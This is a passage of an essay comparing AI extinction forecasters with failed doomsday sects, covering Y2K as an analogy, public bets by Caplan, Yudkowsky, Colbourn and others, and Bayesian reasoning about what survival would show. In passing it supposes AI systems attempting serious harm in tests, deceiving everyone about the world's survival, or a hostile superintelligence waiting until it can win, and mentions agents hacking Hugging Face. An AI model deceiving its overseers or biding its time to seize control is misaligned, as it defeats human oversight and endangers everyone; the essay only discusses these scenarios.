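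In her Christmas message, Martin said that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Mrs Shepard's Pentecostals finally decided that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn a sleeping world. An AI campaigner could similarly say that people had listened to the warnings and so prevented disaster.

That can be true, as the argument over the Year 2000 computer bug shows. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Engineers said the repairs had worked. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy and Russia, which had done much less but had little more trouble. The engineers could answer that some of those countries depended less on computers, or had benefited from repairs that large software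 companies made for everyone.

The quiet New Year couldn't settle this, because after so many repairs both sides could explain it. Systems that nobody had repaired were better evidence. Suppose that ten organisations did nothing, and that each had a 30% chance of a serious failure if the danger was real but 2% if it was mostly imaginary. The chance that all ten escaped is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% if the danger was real, and 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% if it wasn't.

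Someone who was undecided before should then put the chance that the danger was real at about 3%. But engineers also had direct evidence, because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail before repairing it.

AI campaigners would need something similar. For example, a developer might catch a model attempting serious harm in a test, fix the cause, and show that an unrepaired copy still attempts it. Campaigners would also have to show that somebody acted on their warnings. If companies keep building more powerful AI at full speed and nothing terrible happens, campaigners can't credit a pause, because there wasn't one.

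There doesn't yet seem to be a clear case of an AI forecaster using this defence after a miss. Lifland and colleagues have prepared for a legitimate version of it by stating beforehand that their 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### A slower or partial catastrophe

Hiram Edson kept the date of the second coming but said the event had taken place in heaven. Shepard's group reread its recorded prophecies and concluded that they had never predicted an imminent attack. *The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), which compares ancient and modern believers, argues that events can refute a particular expectation, usually based on a literal interpretation, but not the prophecy itself. If so, a forecast is worth listening to only if the forecaster has said which interpretation she means.

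This kind of change is easier because AI forecasters define P(doom) differently. Some include a loss of human control, while others mean only extinction. By 2031 a campaigner could say that mass unemployment, or people's growing dependence on machines, was the catastrophe she had warned about. That would be fair if her earlier writing had given that outcome a separate probability, but an excuse if she had asked for emergency measures because everyone was about to die.

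Soares has made it hard for himself to use this excuse. "I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy," he said on the podcast. "I'm an AI kills all humans guy." He was encouraged when a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because people could see for themselves some of what he warns about, and no permanent damage has come to light. The hack is some evidence for his argument, but it doesn't partly fulfil a prediction of extinction.

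### Leaving

Jensen's sect lost nearly all its followers outside Montana within months, so some AI campaigners might well leave after a quiet 2030. Leaving would make sense for people who joined because time was short and who could now do more good elsewhere, and it wouldn't always mean they had changed their minds. The London organiser describes a doctoral student who was miserable because nobody in his laboratory took the danger seriously. A year later he had quit and felt much better, but he still thought AI would probably kill him.

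Researchers who interview only the remaining campaigners in 2031 will miss those who have left. They could avoid this survivorship bias by choosing a group now, such as the signatories of an open letter, and contacting all of its members after the predicted date.

### Public data, one thinker and the limits of the comparison

Kelly found that a widely accepted authority protects a group better than one leader's revelations do. This suggests that forecasters who use public test scores will cope better with a missed prediction, because they can decide that they misread the trend and still trust the data. Someone who expects doom mainly because Yudkowsky does has less left to trust after a miss, although Yudkowsky, unlike a spirit medium, publishes arguments that she can check.

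This finding is only about whether a group survives. A group that can always reinterpret its data might last for decades and be wrong throughout. Some public data is also only partly disclosed. The newest 2027 forecasts, for example, rely heavily on METR's redacted report about Anthropic, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

The comparison with religious groups also fails for other reasons. The AI risk community has no single predicted date, so its members can't all be disappointed at once. They argue publicly about the dates and publish rival forecasts, which a disappointed reader could adopt without giving up the whole subject. Most importantly, AI is advancing. Nothing that happened in 1955 made Martin's flood more likely, whereas a year that ends without AGI may still bring much more capable AI, which would be a good reason to keep worrying.

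### The bets with Bryan Caplan

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the idea of AI ending the world fanciful, sent Yudkowsky $100 as his side of a bet. He paid in advance because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI beyond its makers' control has ended the world before midnight GMT on 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", or if somebody deliberately destroys the world with an AI that is under control. Yudkowsky can't explain away a loss by claiming that the world only seems to have survived because an AI is deceiving everyone.

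The bet reveals little about what Yudkowsky believed. Doubling money in 13 years takes

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5%

a year above inflation, which is not an extraordinary rate for a loan. As a reader pointed out, the end of the world would cancel an ordinary loan too.

Yudkowsky also explained that his bet with Caplan began as a joke. He had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival. He stressed that the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but added that survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask for. Critics can fairly quote that last remark in 2030, but it would be unfair to present the bet as a confident prophecy.

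Colbourn has risked more. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which he takes $250 and agrees to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on the same date, less than four years later. He is paying a real interest rate of more than 19% a year. In an earlier bet, he staked €10,000 that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. He explained that a smaller sum wouldn't have had the same impact, and he had offered to go up to $250,000.

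He made the 2030 bet before losing the 2027 one, so nobody can say he invented a later date to explain a failure. It will still be worth checking in January 2028 whether he lowers his 90% and campaigns more than he did in 2027.

Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow as much as possible and enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing this. That is a good argument against anyone who claims to be certain. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% would be ruined by the debt if doom didn't come. She may also prefer trying to prevent the disaster to enjoying the time left.

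### Superhuman AI without a catastrophe

If 2030 passes quietly, that would mainly test predictions about timing. Soares and Yudkowsky's central claim is that a superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The strongest evidence against that claim would be people surviving after such a machine is built.

How strong that evidence is depends on how long they survive. Suppose an observer is undecided between two theories.

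| Time since superintelligence arrived | Chance of survival so far on the pessimistic theory | Chance on the optimistic theory | Probability of the pessimistic theory if people survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 50% | 97% | 34% |
| Five years | 10% | 92% | 10% |

Soares said that an escaped AI would probably act faster than the one in his book, so even one quiet year should count heavily against him.

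Pessimists would likely say that the machine isn't really superintelligent, that it is waiting until it can win, or that its developers found a way to make it safe. Any of these could be true, and the third would be good news. Pessimists could make these defences more believable by saying now which abilities would count as superintelligence, how long a hostile one would wait, and which safety methods they expect to fail.

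A commenter under Caplan's 2017 post describes an older bet, in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept those odds only if he thinks there is less than a 1% chance of having to pay. The bet could be hard to settle, because he could take survival as proof that the AI was aligned.

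In Manifold's market *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, users bet play money on whether he would thoroughly and unambiguously admit error within 24 months of the economy becoming mostly automated. In April 2025, they gave it a 34% chance. Even then, he might have a fair reason to refuse, because machines could do most jobs without being superintelligent.

### If the capability forecasts come true

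AI may instead arrive on schedule, and then the sceptics will have to explain why they were wrong. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, bet on longer timelines. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they win if no more than one of a list of AI milestones occurs by the end of 2029. Caplan made a separate bet over whether AI could pass his exams in 2029, and in September 2024 Manifold users gave him only a 7% chance of winning.

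Caplan accepts that AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the risk of extinction. These views are consistent, because a machine that passes economics exams may be harmless. His economic forecast is easier to prove wrong. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically enough by the end of 2044, for instance through a fourfold rise in output, but Caplan himself judges whether it has.

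*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has the largest stakes. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have staked $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. The economist Benjamin Moll has staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho has staked $200,000. At those odds, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen need only a 20% chance of winning to break even on average, so losing wouldn't prove that the bet was foolish.

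Ho's bet shows that sceptics make commitments too. If growth does reach 15%, he will have made an expensive mistake over a specific public belief, and he will have allies who share that belief. Having to pay will also make the failure hard to deny.

| Date | Forecast or bet |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Ryan Greenblatt's proposed deadline for judging Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" |
| End of 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, which Lifland and colleagues think likely in 2027, and AGI at 35–65% |
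| End of 2027 | Colbourn's €10,000 bet on extinction |
| End of 2029 | Barnett and Besiroglu's bet on longer timelines |
| 1 January 2030 | Caplan's bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn |
| Mid-2030 | The London guests' 75% chance that AI kills everyone |
| End of 2033 | The $300,000 bet on economic growth |
| Autumn 2036 | Soares's better-than-even chance that humanity doesn't last another decade |
| End of 2044 | Caplan's bet with Karnofsky |

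If the optimists lost an extinction bet, nobody would survive to record it, so a row of wins for Caplan could look more impressive than it is. Even if each of three independent bets carried a 20% risk of extinction, the optimists would have a 51% chance of winning all three.
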